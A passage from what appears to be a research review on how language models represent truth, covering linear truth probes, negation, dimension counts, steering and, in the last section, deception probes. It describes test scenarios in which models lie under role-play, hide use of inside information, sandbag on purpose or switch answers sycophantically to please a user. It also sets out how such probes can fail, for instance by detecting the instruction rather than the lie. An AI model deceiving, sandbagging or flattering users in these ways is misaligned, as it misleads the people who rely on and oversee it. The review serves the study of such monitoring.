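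The last row of the table raises a different problem, because a direction from text that wasn't factual still had a large effect on the Spanish statements. This likely and unlikely text ended in either the model's most probable next word or its hundredth most probable. The direction could have worked through probability, since a Spanish statement's probability and its truth have a correlation of 0.95. All the test statements were also affirmative, so a push towards "these two words belong together" would have looked like a push towards "true". The direction from cities and their negations is better evidence, because most of this association should cancel when the dataset contains both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France".

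### Why negation needs a second dimension

Levinstein and Herrmann had already found that a truth probe trained on affirmative statements failed on statements containing "not". Marks and Tegmark found a possible reason. In the middle layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was almost at right angles to the direction that separated true from false negations of those statements. They suggested that the model represents both truth and some other feature, such as "close association", that is positively correlated with truth in affirmative statements and negatively correlated with it in negated ones.

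Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, turned this into a formula. They used affirmative and negated statements on six topics, including chemical symbols and the home countries of inventors, and approximated each activation as

activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for statements of that topic and polarity (affirmative or negated). τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so only when the statements are affirmative, and it points the opposite way when they are negated. Both vectors are found by a least-squares fit.

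Suppose that t_G and t_P are at right angles, with lengths of 2 and 3, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The four kinds of statement then have these average positions along t_G and t_P:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | "Paris is in France" (2, 3) | "Paris is in Japan" (−2, −3) |
| Negated | "Paris is not in Japan" (2, −3) | "Paris is not in France" (−2, 3) |

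A probe trained only on affirmative statements points along (2, 3). It gives true affirmative statements an average score of +3.6 and false ones −3.6, so it classifies almost all of them correctly. But it gives true negated statements an average of −1.4 and false ones +1.4, so it classifies only 8% of them correctly. A probe along t_G is 98% accurate on both affirmative and negated statements.

The second number in each cell is positive whenever a statement mentions Paris and France together, whether or not the statement is true. So t_P behaves just like the association feature Marks and Tegmark proposed.

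Bürger and colleagues found this pattern in layer 12 of LLaMA-3-8B and a similar one in five other models. On topics left out of training, t_G had an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. t_P had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements but close to 0 for negated ones.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a single-author preprint on small language models, reports the same reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction derived from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The affirmative and negated truth directions had a cosine of −0.415, so if they are equally long, t_P must be about 1.6 times as long as t_G. The top component of the differences between true and false statements had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P but only 0.157 with t_G. A method that looks for the largest variation within pairs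 would therefore have found association instead of truth.

The balance between the two directions changes with depth and model size. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the one for their negations in early layers, at right angles to it in middle layers, and shared with it in late ones. In the formula, this means t_P is much longer than t_G in early layers, the two are equally long in middle layers, and t_G dominates in late ones. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar change with scale. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but the same in the 70-billion-parameter one. The same statements could therefore give a count of one or two dimensions, depending on the layer and the model.

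The count also depends on whether the goal is to read truth or erase it. One direction, t_G, is enough to read truth from both affirmative and negated statements, but erasing it requires removing a second direction, t_P. With t_G gone, true and false affirmative statements still separate along t_P, and so do negated ones, with the sign reversed.

t_G could classify both affirmative and negated statements even if the model had no general representation of truth. If the two kinds of statement had unrelated truth directions at right angles, the sum of those directions would still classify both, as a + b did for cities and arithmetic in the first section. Results on new kinds of statement are stronger evidence of a general representation. True and false comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separated along t_G but not along t_P, although the training data contained no number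 comparisons. Bürger and colleagues also built a classifier from t_G and a direction for polarity. After training on simple facts alone, it correctly sorted 94% of 104 clear lies and honest replies in role-playing scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS.

### What lies outside the two dimensions

Bürger and colleagues also counted dimensions by applying principal component analysis to average activations, taken separately for the true and the false statements in each topic. For affirmative statements, the first component explained about 60% of the variance. When they added negated statements, the first two components together explained a little over 60%. Adding German translations or statements joined by "and" or "or" produced no prominent third component.

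This leaves room for a lot of truth-related variation outside the two dimensions. Suppose that each of the six topics has its own truth direction for affirmative statements, made up of a part of length c that all topics share and a private part of length f at right angles to everything else. The first component then explains

(6c² + f²) / (6c² + 6f²)

of the variance. If the shared and private parts are equally long, this is 7/12, or 58%, which is close to the observed figure. A single prominent component is therefore compatible with half of each topic's truth signal being private to that topic. Some of the remaining 40% must be sampling noise, however, since each average comes from a limited number of statements.

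A second test confirmed that some of the truth signal is specific to a topic. After Bürger and colleagues deleted both t_G and t_P, a new direction trained on statements about cities still separated true statements about cities from false ones, but it didn't work on other topics. They conclude that truth takes up at least two dimensions. Later experiments tested transfer between kinds of truth to see how much of the signal is specific to one kind.

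### Two to eight dimensions trained on labels

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, measured how many dimensions factual truth takes up in 11 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main data were TruthfulQA questions, each followed by a correct or incorrect answer that the researchers supplied. They recorded the activation at the last token and reduced it to between 1 and 32 dimensions with partial least squares (PLS). PLS finds the direction that covaries most with the labels, then repeats the search on the remaining variation. They trained a probe on each reduced version and measured its AUROC on new questions.

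| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.758 | 0.746 | 0.720 | 0.621 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.828 | 0.882 | 0.892 | 0.896 | 0.890 | 0.843 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.860 | 0.888 | 0.899 | 0.902 | 0.899 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.895 | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.923 | 0.910 | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.949 | 0.943 | 0.939 |

Every model did best with between two and eight dimensions. Cho and colleagues conclude that correctness occupies a subspace of that size, but this doesn't follow from the scores. With two classes, the best linear probe uses a single direction however many dimensions are available, so extra dimensions only help it find a better direction. The first PLS direction is the difference of means, and the paper's scores for one PLS dimension and for the difference of means agree to three decimal places in all nine models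 where it reports both.

Uneven noise would explain why accuracy improves from one dimension to several. In the two-neuron example from the first section, where one neuron is twice as noisy as the other, a probe restricted to the line between the class centres is 96.3% accurate, while one that can use both dimensions is 98.7% accurate. A PLS sweep would peak at two dimensions, although the classes differ only along one line. In the 11 models, a single dimension gives 83% to 95% of the best probe's improvement over chance.

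Cho and colleagues regard the decline at higher dimensions as the most informative part of the result, arguing that if correctness were spread over many directions, adding dimensions would at worst make no difference. But a signal spread thinly over many directions could produce the same decline, since each extra dimension would add a little signal and a lot of estimation error. The 32-dimensional subspace contains all the smaller ones, so it can't hold less information. Performance falls because the probe, trained on only about a thousand examples, fits chance patterns in its training data. In an erasure test, a GPT-2 probe on intact activations separated its training examples perfectly, whereas the best score on new questions was about 0.8.

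Repeating the sweep with more labels would show how much of the decline comes from overfitting. The count already seems unstable. With eight dimensions, the AUROC for Qwen2-7B rose from 0.869 with 100 labels to 0.907 with 400, and was still rising. A second sweep on the same model and questions, with a slightly different procedure, peaked at 12 dimensions instead of 5. For nine of the 11 models, the paper's main probes scored higher than any point in the sweep (for example, 0.93 against 0.86 for Gemma-2-2B). If those probes used whole activations, as the method section suggests, the chosen subspaces left out useful information.

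The result on class averages is more convincing. Within an eight-dimensional PLS subspace, Cho and colleagues classified each answer by whether it was closer to the average correct activation or the average incorrect one. In nine models, this method's AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a trained probe in the same subspace. They used labels to select the subspace, so the method still involves training, but class averages in whole activations also scored between 0.72 and 0.91. Using two or three averages per class made the results slightly worse in Qwen2-7B. Most of the readable information therefore seems to be a shift between two averages, at least within a subspace that PLS selects for such shifts.

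### What erasing, swapping and steering add

Cho and colleagues erased the correctness direction in five models, and probe scores fell to between 0.48 and 0.51, as expected from the *LEACE* theorem for any two-class label. They acknowledge that erasure can't put a limit on how many dimensions correctness takes up, but they still treat the result as showing that the direction is necessary for detecting correctness, which it shows only for linear probes.

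They base their claim about the number of causal dimensions on distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which dimensions to swap between two activations. The best results came with one to five dimensions, so they conclude that at most five carry the causal effect. However, they ran DAS on stored activations and trained it to change a classifier's prediction, without letting the language model finish its computation, so the results don't show how many dimensions the language model uses. The scores also barely depended on the number of dimensions.

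| Model | 1 dimension | Best score (dimensions) | 32 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.751 | 0.762 (5) | 0.735 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.784 | 0.784 (1) | 0.750 |
| Llama-3B | 0.943 | 0.944 (3) | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.924 | 0.927 (3) | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.916 (3) | 0.894 |

One dimension comes within 0.011 of the best score in every model. If the scores are evidence of how many dimensions factual truth takes up, they support one at least as strongly as five.

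In the steering experiment, Cho and colleagues pushed Qwen2-7B's activations along the probe's direction while the model answered 617 new questions. Its error rate was 56% without steering, 61% with the strongest push towards incorrect answers, and 52% with the strongest push towards correct ones. The reported effect of 9.1 percentage points is the unrounded difference between the two pushes, so only about half of it is an improvement over the unsteered model. Pushing along a random direction, or along one at right angles to the probe's, changed the error rate by less than one point.

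This is reasonable evidence that Qwen2-7B's output depends on the direction, but it doesn't show how many dimensions are involved, because the experiment tested only one. The scoring is also crude, because an answer counted as correct if it shared more words with the listed correct answers than with the incorrect ones. A push that changed only the wording could therefore affect the score. In five other models the effect ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points. It was smallest in Gemma-2-2B, where pushing along the direction at right angles to the probe's changed the error rate by more, 4.5 points the other way.

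These results apply mainly to answers that the researchers supplied. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, the class averages had an AUROC of 0.957 for supplied answers and 0.688 for answers that Qwen2-7B generated. A subspace that contains almost all the readable information in one setting may miss much of it in another.

### Familiar and unfamiliar facts

Vicidomini suggests that the number of dimensions depends on how well the model knows the facts. The preprint uses pairs of affirmative sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". It defines a single axis as the direction along which the two activations in a pair differ most, much like the top component in the CCS experiments. Finding this axis requires only the pairing and one label to decide which end means "true". Vicidomini then compared the axis with a supervised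 probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B's activations for single sentences.

| Statements | Single axis | Supervised probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 pairs of familiar facts | 0.938 | 0.989 | 0.051 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.854 | 0.062 |
| 250 pairs from CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.841 | 0.203 |

CounterFact is a collection of facts, many of them obscure, paired with false alternatives. Qwen2.5-1.5B correctly completed only 32% of a sample of 200 statements from it. Vicidomini argues that a single direction holds most of the truth signal for facts the model knows, and that the signal is more spread out for facts it doesn't know.

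The supervised probe also uses a single direction and reaches 0.989 on the familiar facts, so the gap doesn't measure how spread out the signal is. It shows only that the direction along which pairs differ most isn't the best one for reading truth in single sentences. This is probably partly because variation in topic cancels within a pair but interferes with single sentences. Adding the second direction in the same ranking made almost no difference (0.931 on familiar facts and 0.795 on CounterFact), so the information the first direction misses must lie further down the ranking.

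The gaps for the first two sets are too similar to support the claim about knowledge. They differ by 0.011, while the preprint gives the sampling error of an AUROC as 0.022 for 250 pairs, and the familiar set has only 45 pairs. The larger gap for the mixed data is probably real, but Vicidomini attributes it mainly to the variety of the material, since a single axis has to work for statements with different truth directions.

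Vicidomini also measured the gap on CounterFact in 14 models and reports that it shrinks as knowledge grows within each model family. The published figures don't bear this out:

| Models | Facts completed correctly | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B | 28%, 32%, 38% | 0.057, 0.062, 0.051 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 3B | 36%, 42% | 0.141, 0.118 |
| Gemma 2 2B, base and instruction-tuned | 36%, 34% | 0.098, 0.007 |
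| Granite 1B, 3B | 26%, 34% | 0.144, 0.150 |

Only the Llama models follow the pattern throughout. In Qwen2.5 the gap rises before it falls, and the results for both Gemma and Granite contradict the claim. A small gap can also mean that neither method works well, as in OLMo-2-1B, where the gap is 0.028 because the supervised probe reaches only 0.644.

Theory gives some reason to expect that truth is harder to read for unfamiliar facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones, so that distinguishing true from false helped the network predict later text. The network first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false linearly. A model that hasn't memorised a fact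 has little basis for classifying a statement about it as true or false. That would weaken the truth signal, which fits the supervised probe's drop from 0.989 to 0.854, but a weaker signal need not occupy more dimensions. A better test of Vicidomini's idea would compare known and unknown facts within the same model and dataset.

### The effect of a final full stop

Vicidomini's most useful result comes from a control that changes one punctuation mark. The main experiments end every sentence with a full stop and read the activation there. Before the first layer, that activation is identical for both sentences in a pair, so a probe on it has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Any difference at the full stop in later layers must come from information the model has moved there from earlier words.

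Without the full stop, the last token is the answer itself, such as "star" or "planet". At this token, the average gap between the axis and the supervised probe across six models fell from 0.094 to 0.016. The gap disappeared in one model, and in another the axis did slightly better than the probe. Truth would have looked one-dimensional in nearly every model. Vicidomini attributes this to the probe now partly detecting which word the answer was. Even before the first layer, probes had an average AUROC of 0.534. This is only slightly above chance, so something the model computes at the answer word, perhaps how expected the word was, probably contributes too.

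When Marks and Tegmark read activations at the last word instead of the punctuation mark, the top components sometimes grouped all statements ending in "China", whether true or false. Cho and colleagues read the last token of each supplied answer, so their counts may also depend partly on the answer's words.

Researchers who count dimensions therefore need to state which token the activations came from. They can check for leakage by running the same probe before the first layer. If it does better than chance there, some of its accuracy comes from the text itself. Measuring truth at the full stop can also mislead, because a model may not gather everything it has computed about a statement at that point. Marks and Tegmark found that the largest LLaMA-2 model gathered this information there less consistently than the smaller ones.

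## Whether different kinds of truth share a direction

The evidence in the previous section comes mostly from short factual statements. Arithmetic statements, moral judgements and claims about fictional characters can also be true or false, and a model can give a wrong answer because it lacks the fact or because a user has pushed for that answer. Researchers disagree about whether a single direction distinguishes true from false in all these cases.

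### One hyperplane or several notions of truth

A probe's hyperplane is the boundary between the activations the probe labels true and those it labels false. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, asked whether one hyperplane could work for every task. They collected 49 datasets from 17 kinds of task, including trivia and summarisation, and paired correct answers with incorrect ones. They trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 kinds of task and tested them on the eight datasets from the other three. The table gives their average accuracy on those eight for LLaMA-2-7B-chat.

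| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression trained only on TruthfulQA | 54% |
| Asking the model whether the answer is correct | 65% |
| Logistic regression trained on the 41 datasets | 69% |
| Difference of means from the 41 datasets | 70% |
| Logistic regression trained on examples from all 49 datasets | 79% |

The first probe was 82% accurate on TruthfulQA itself, so most of what it had learned was specific to that dataset. More varied training data closed about two thirds of the gap between guessing and a probe trained on examples from the test datasets. Ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

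This is good evidence that different tasks share some of the signal, but not that they share one direction in the residual stream. Liu and colleagues fed their probe the joined outputs of several attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) from different layers. The heads that are informative about trivia may differ from those that are informative about summaries, and a probe that takes both sets as input can add their signals together.

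In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion, that models encode "multiple, distinct notions of truth". They had four models answer questions from ten datasets, trained a probe on each dataset to detect wrong answers, and tested it on the other nine. The probes usually beat chance on the other datasets, but they rarely beat a simpler detector that used only the model's output scores for the answer's tokens. The exceptions were mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as trivia and questions about film roles.

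The comparison with output scores suggests that much of the shared signal is the model's confidence, though confidence could itself lie along a shared direction. The transfer scores are also inflated, because the researchers treated an AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, so a probe that got a new dataset backwards counted as a success.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found a similar pattern across seven datasets. Probes transferred between sets of general trivia questions but not to biology or mathematics. A probe trained on six datasets did not work well on the seventh, and neither did any weighted sum of the six separate probes. However, a probe trained on all seven did almost as well as the seven specialised ones. One direction was therefore nearly enough for all seven tasks, although the researchers could find it only with labels from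 each.

Their other evidence for separate directions is weaker. They call probes nearly orthogonal if the cosine between them is below 0.5, but two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so probes can meet this threshold and still be much more aligned than chance. They also found that probes trained with an L1 penalty on different tasks used mostly different neurons. As with the hallucination neurons, the penalty may have led the probes to use different neurons that carry the same signal.

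The disagreement may arise partly because Liu and colleagues tested probes on answers that the researchers supplied, while the other two groups tested them on answers that the models wrote. A probe can predict whether a model's own answer will be right by detecting how hard the question is. In one of the models that Orgad and colleagues studied, a probe applied at the end of a trivia question, before the model had written anything, predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.85 for a probe applied at the answer. There is little reason to expect the direction that indicates difficult arithmetic to match the one that indicates obscure trivia, even if the model represents truth in the same way for both.

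### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both sides are right, because a model has some truth directions that work in every domain, others that work in only one, and others in between. Their main tests used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whose activations have 8,192 dimensions, and five kinds of statement:

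- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (whether a described action is wrong)

They also built two datasets about lying. For sycophantic lying, they first recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice science questions. They then asked again, adding a biography of a user with a doctorate who favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer. The matching honest case had the same question and biography, but the user favoured the model's original answer.

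For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. False statements followed the user's request, so the researchers labelled them honest and labelled true statements as lies. These labels separate literal truth from compliance with the request, though many people wouldn't call a true statement a lie just because it went against the request.

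Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 when tested on the kind of data it was trained on. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the others. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. These probes scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying, and a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth.

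The score of 0.28 is below chance largely because of the labelling. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0 when transferred between ordinary and expectation-inverted statements, and one that tracked compliance perfectly would score 1. A score near 0.5 could mean that the probe mixes the two about equally. The same thing happened with negation, where a direction that flipped sign on negated statements could cancel the general truth direction.

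Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well on each as the best specialised probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single domain fails to find it.

Joint training can succeed even when the domains have nothing in common, as the example of cities and arithmetic showed. If the five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying had seven separate directions at right angles, with signals as strong as in that example, a probe along the sum of those directions would still have an AUROC of 0.98 on each domain. A better test is to leave a whole domain out of training. The transfer results for the five kinds of truth amount to such a test, and they support a shared direction. For the two kinds of lying, the joint probe had to be trained on examples of the lying it was meant to detect. Ying and colleagues warn that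 new kinds of deception may escape even a broadly trained probe.

### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Several papers infer separate truth directions from low cosines between probes. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), for example, compared directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA in five models and found no cosine above 0.31. Ying and colleagues show that such figures can be misleading and propose a different measure, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For probe directions w_A and w_B, it is

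cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / [√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. If the activations varied equally in every direction, this would be the ordinary cosine. Otherwise it gives more weight to the directions along which the activations vary most.

Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Probe A adds them and probe B subtracts the second from the first, so their weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The ordinary cosine between these weights is 0, but the two probes nearly always agree. For example, the activation (10, 1) scores 11 on A and 9 on B, and (−10, 1) scores −9 and −11. The probes' Mahalanobis similarity is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98. The ordinary cosine can also overstate similarity. Probes with weights of (0.3, 1) and (−0.3, 1) mostly disagree, and their Mahalanobis similarity is −0.8, but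 their cosine is 0.83.

The problem gets worse in a large model. According to the paper's main text, the activations effectively fill fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions (the appendix gives fewer than 200). Suppose two probes have identical weights in 100 active dimensions and unrelated weights of the same size in the other 8,092. Their ordinary cosine would be about 0.01 (100/8,192), even though they would give almost the same score to every activation.

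Across pairs of domains, the Mahalanobis similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. In simulations with five data distributions, the Mahalanobis similarity explained at least 95%, while the ordinary cosine explained between 1% and 55%.

The close fit is less surprising given that the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. The probe trained on the test domain is nearly perfect there, so any probe whose scores rise and fall with its scores must also rank true statements above false ones. The measure is good for checking whether two probes really differ, but it can't be used to predict transfer to an unlabelled domain, because w_B is trained on that domain's labels.

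Low ordinary cosine similarities are therefore weak evidence that a model has separate truth directions. The failed transfers that Azizian and colleagues found are stronger evidence, because they don't depend on how one measures an angle.

### General and domain-specific directions

Ying and colleagues devised Stratified INLP, a two-stage version of INLP, to look for both kinds of direction in the same activations. In the first stage, they train a probe on all the domains together, delete its direction, and repeat. They then do the same for groups of related domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth. In the second stage, they train on one domain at a time, using what remains of the activations.

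The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test of deception about insider trading, and the next four also did well across domains. After the researchers deleted the general and group directions, each remaining direction was still highly accurate in its own domain but mostly at chance in others.

The five general directions don't show that general truth has five dimensions, because several perpendicular probes can each pick up part of one difference of means, as with Roger's twenty CCS probes. The researchers also chose how many directions to delete, and the paper reports that number inconsistently, giving 14 shared directions in the main text and 21 or 22 in the appendix. The domain-specific directions are more informative, because if all domains shared a single direction, deleting it would not leave accurate probes that work in only one domain.

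An erasure experiment supports this. The researchers used LEACE to remove one of the five kinds of truth and then retrained all the probes. Probes for that kind fell to chance, as the theorem guarantees, but probes for the other four were still perfect on their own domains. If all five kinds had shared exactly one direction, every probe would have failed. Their directions may still be very similar. Suppose two truth directions have a cosine of 0.8, and each class centre in the second domain lies six standard deviations of the noise from the midpoint. Erasing the first direction leaves each centre 6 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 3.6 standard deviations from the midpoint, which is enough for over 99.9% accuracy.

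The erasure also reduced transfer between only some of the remaining domains, which suggests that some directions are common to only a few domains. Ying and colleagues fitted a model to these results and found that most of the "capacity" for truth was in subspaces that three to six domains share. The model assumes that the amount by which a probe's AUROC exceeds chance is the sum of the capacities it can use. Real scores don't add up this way. In the 4,096-neuron example, half the neurons already gave 98% accuracy, so the result doesn't measure the number of dimensions.

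### Reading truth and steering with it

The general directions were good for detecting truth but not for steering. Ying and colleagues tested steering on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 factual questions. They paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured how much steering changed the right answer's log-probability minus the wrong one's. Steering along 14 domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

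These effects are small. The odds of the right answer over the wrong one rose by about 5% in the first case and fell by about 7% in the second. The pushes mostly strengthened or weakened right answers the model already favoured, and had almost no effect where it favoured the wrong one. The paper doesn't compare them with pushes in random directions, so some of the difference may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

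If the pattern holds up, a likely explanation is that the general direction is a combination of more specific ones. A probe along such a combination can work in every domain, but only part of a push along it acts along the direction that matters for a given task. With 14 unrelated directions of equal weight, that part would be 1/√14, or 27%. This explains why the effect would be weak, but not why it would be harmful. The harm could come from the sycophancy component, because the sycophancy direction on its own lowered the difference even more than the general direction did. All the test questions were factual, so the experiment doesn't show whether the general direction would help with other kinds of truth.

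Widely shared directions may still be able to steer a model despite this result. In Marks and Tegmark's experiments, a direction derived from statements about cities and their negations almost completely changed the model's answers about Spanish translations. However, their prompts asked the model to label statements true or false, while the questions here asked for a fact, and a model may use different information for the two tasks.

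### Base and chat models

Sycophancy is closer to other kinds of untruth in base models, which have learned only to predict text, than in the chat models made from them. Ying and colleagues trained probes on four of the five kinds of truth, leaving out ethics, and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version. The two Qwen chat models showed a similar decline only when the probes were more strongly regularised.

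The researchers suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The two changes occur together, but they didn't test whether moving the directions closer again would make a chat model less sycophantic. Even in the base models, a probe for ordinary truth would miss much of the sycophancy. Anyone who wants to detect sycophantic answers in a chat model should include examples of them in the probe's training data.

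### Layers, prompts and difficulty

The statements in these experiments cover different subjects but are mostly easy to judge. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) instead varied difficulty within two subjects, city locations and arithmetic. They tested four models of up to 9 billion parameters. The city statements ranged from "The city of Paris is in France" to counts of how many cities on a list are in a given country, and the arithmetic involved one, two or three operations.

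In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the truth of simple factual statements could be read from activations in early to middle layers, but the truth of arithmetic and counting statements could be read only in much later layers. Probes trained on affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, while probes trained at the middle layers worked on both. The polarity direction from the previous section explained 38% of truth-related variance at layer 7 and less in later layers. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, the polarity direction and the general truth direction each explained about 33%. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional result as a transitional stage between earlier and later layers.

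At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step arithmetic had an average AUROC of 0.96 on three kinds of factual statement. Arithmetic and geography can evidently share much of their truth signal when researchers supply the statements. But when models produced the answers, Azizian and colleagues found that the signal for mathematics differed from that for other subjects.

Probes transferred poorly to harder statements. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about truth in the longer lists, but the first probe's direction missed most of it. Accuracy dropped once lists had three cities. When a statement says that both cities in a list of two are in a given country, the model can take a shortcut by checking each city without counting.

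With three-step arithmetic, the signal itself was often weak. Even a probe trained on such equations scored only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the equation was correct. This result is weak evidence on whether arithmetic and factual truth share a direction, because a probe can't find a signal the model hasn't computed. The researchers didn't check how often the models could solve these problems, and the harder statements were also longer.

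Asking "Is the following correct?" before each statement also changed the probes. For the reasons above, their low cosine similarity to probes trained on the bare statements is only weak evidence of a difference, but transfer changed too. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred poorly to simple facts without the question but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. Replacing the question with a nonsense sentence also changed the directions but didn't improve transfer, so the improvement probably comes from asking the model to judge the statement.

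A change in wording can also weaken the truth signal itself. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order and translation into French or Spanish, then trained new probes on the altered text. Because these probes were trained and tested on the same kind of text, a change of direction alone can't explain a lower score. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements but did steadily worse as the text became less like what the model normally sees. Negation was an exception, since the new nonlinear probes did as well on negated statements as on the originals. This confirms that earlier probes failed on negation because of their direction, not because the information was missing.

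Haller and colleagues conclude that models' knowledge is tied to superficial features of the text. The results for typos may have a simpler explanation, since a misspelled name could prevent the model from identifying what the statement is about. Unusual word order and translation are better tests because they keep the words or the meaning intact, although automatic translation can introduce errors. The decline was steepest in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the largest model they tested, and almost absent in Gemma 3 4B.

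## Deception probes and the dimensions that transfer

Deception probes are meant to detect when a model deliberately misleads someone, for instance by hiding how it reached a decision. A false answer isn't deceptive if the model has the fact wrong. As with truth, researchers disagree about how many dimensions the signal occupies, and a probe trained on one kind of deception often fails on another.

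### How a deception probe is trained and tested

Most later studies build on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The team worked with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and trained their main probe on pairs of conversations. In each pair, the model is told to be honest in one conversation and dishonest in the other. Its reply in both is the same true fact, cut off five tokens before the end so that the sentence could still finish truthfully or falsely.

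They recorded activations at layer 22 of 80 for each token of the cut-off reply and rescaled each neuron's activations to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then trained a logistic regression probe with a strong L2 penalty. To score a new reply, they averaged the probe's scores over its tokens.

The test data looked quite different. In Roleplaying, the model plays a character with a reason to lie. In Insider Trading Report, it acts as a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information. In Insider Trading Confirm, someone asks it to confirm that it did not use inside information. In Sandbagging, the model has instructions to do badly on some tasks. The probe had an AUROC of 0.964 on Roleplaying, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported scores of up to 0.999. They considered such probes promising for monitoring but not yet a robust defence.

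The same recipe did less well on a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, got an AUROC of only 0.706 on Roleplaying and think the model's size is the likely reason. But the probe scored above 0.95 on another set of 54 examples, AI Liar, in which the honest and deceptive versions have identical replies and differ only in the system prompt (the instructions placed before the conversation). In their version of Roleplaying, the system prompt is the same and the replies differ.

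### Reading the lie or the instruction

A probe trained on these pairs could be detecting either an intention to deceive or an instruction to deceive, because only the instruction differs within a pair. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) checks this directly in Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. For the main dataset, each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give a false answer. Probes on the last token of the reply had an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every model size.

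However, between 29% and 41% of the supposedly deceptive replies contained the correct answer because the model had failed to lie, and the probes scored just as well on these replies.

| Model | Model lied | Model answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

The crude check for lies searched each reply for the exact listed answer, so a reply containing "World War II" counted as a lie when the listed answer was "WWII". Such errors are unlikely to explain why the scores are almost identical. A classifier based on the words in the replies did little better than guessing, and the probes already exceeded 0.98 in the first fifth of the layers. Both results suggest that the probes detect a trace of the instruction. Kumar accepts this reading but points out that a model might also represent an intention to deceive that it then fails to carry out.

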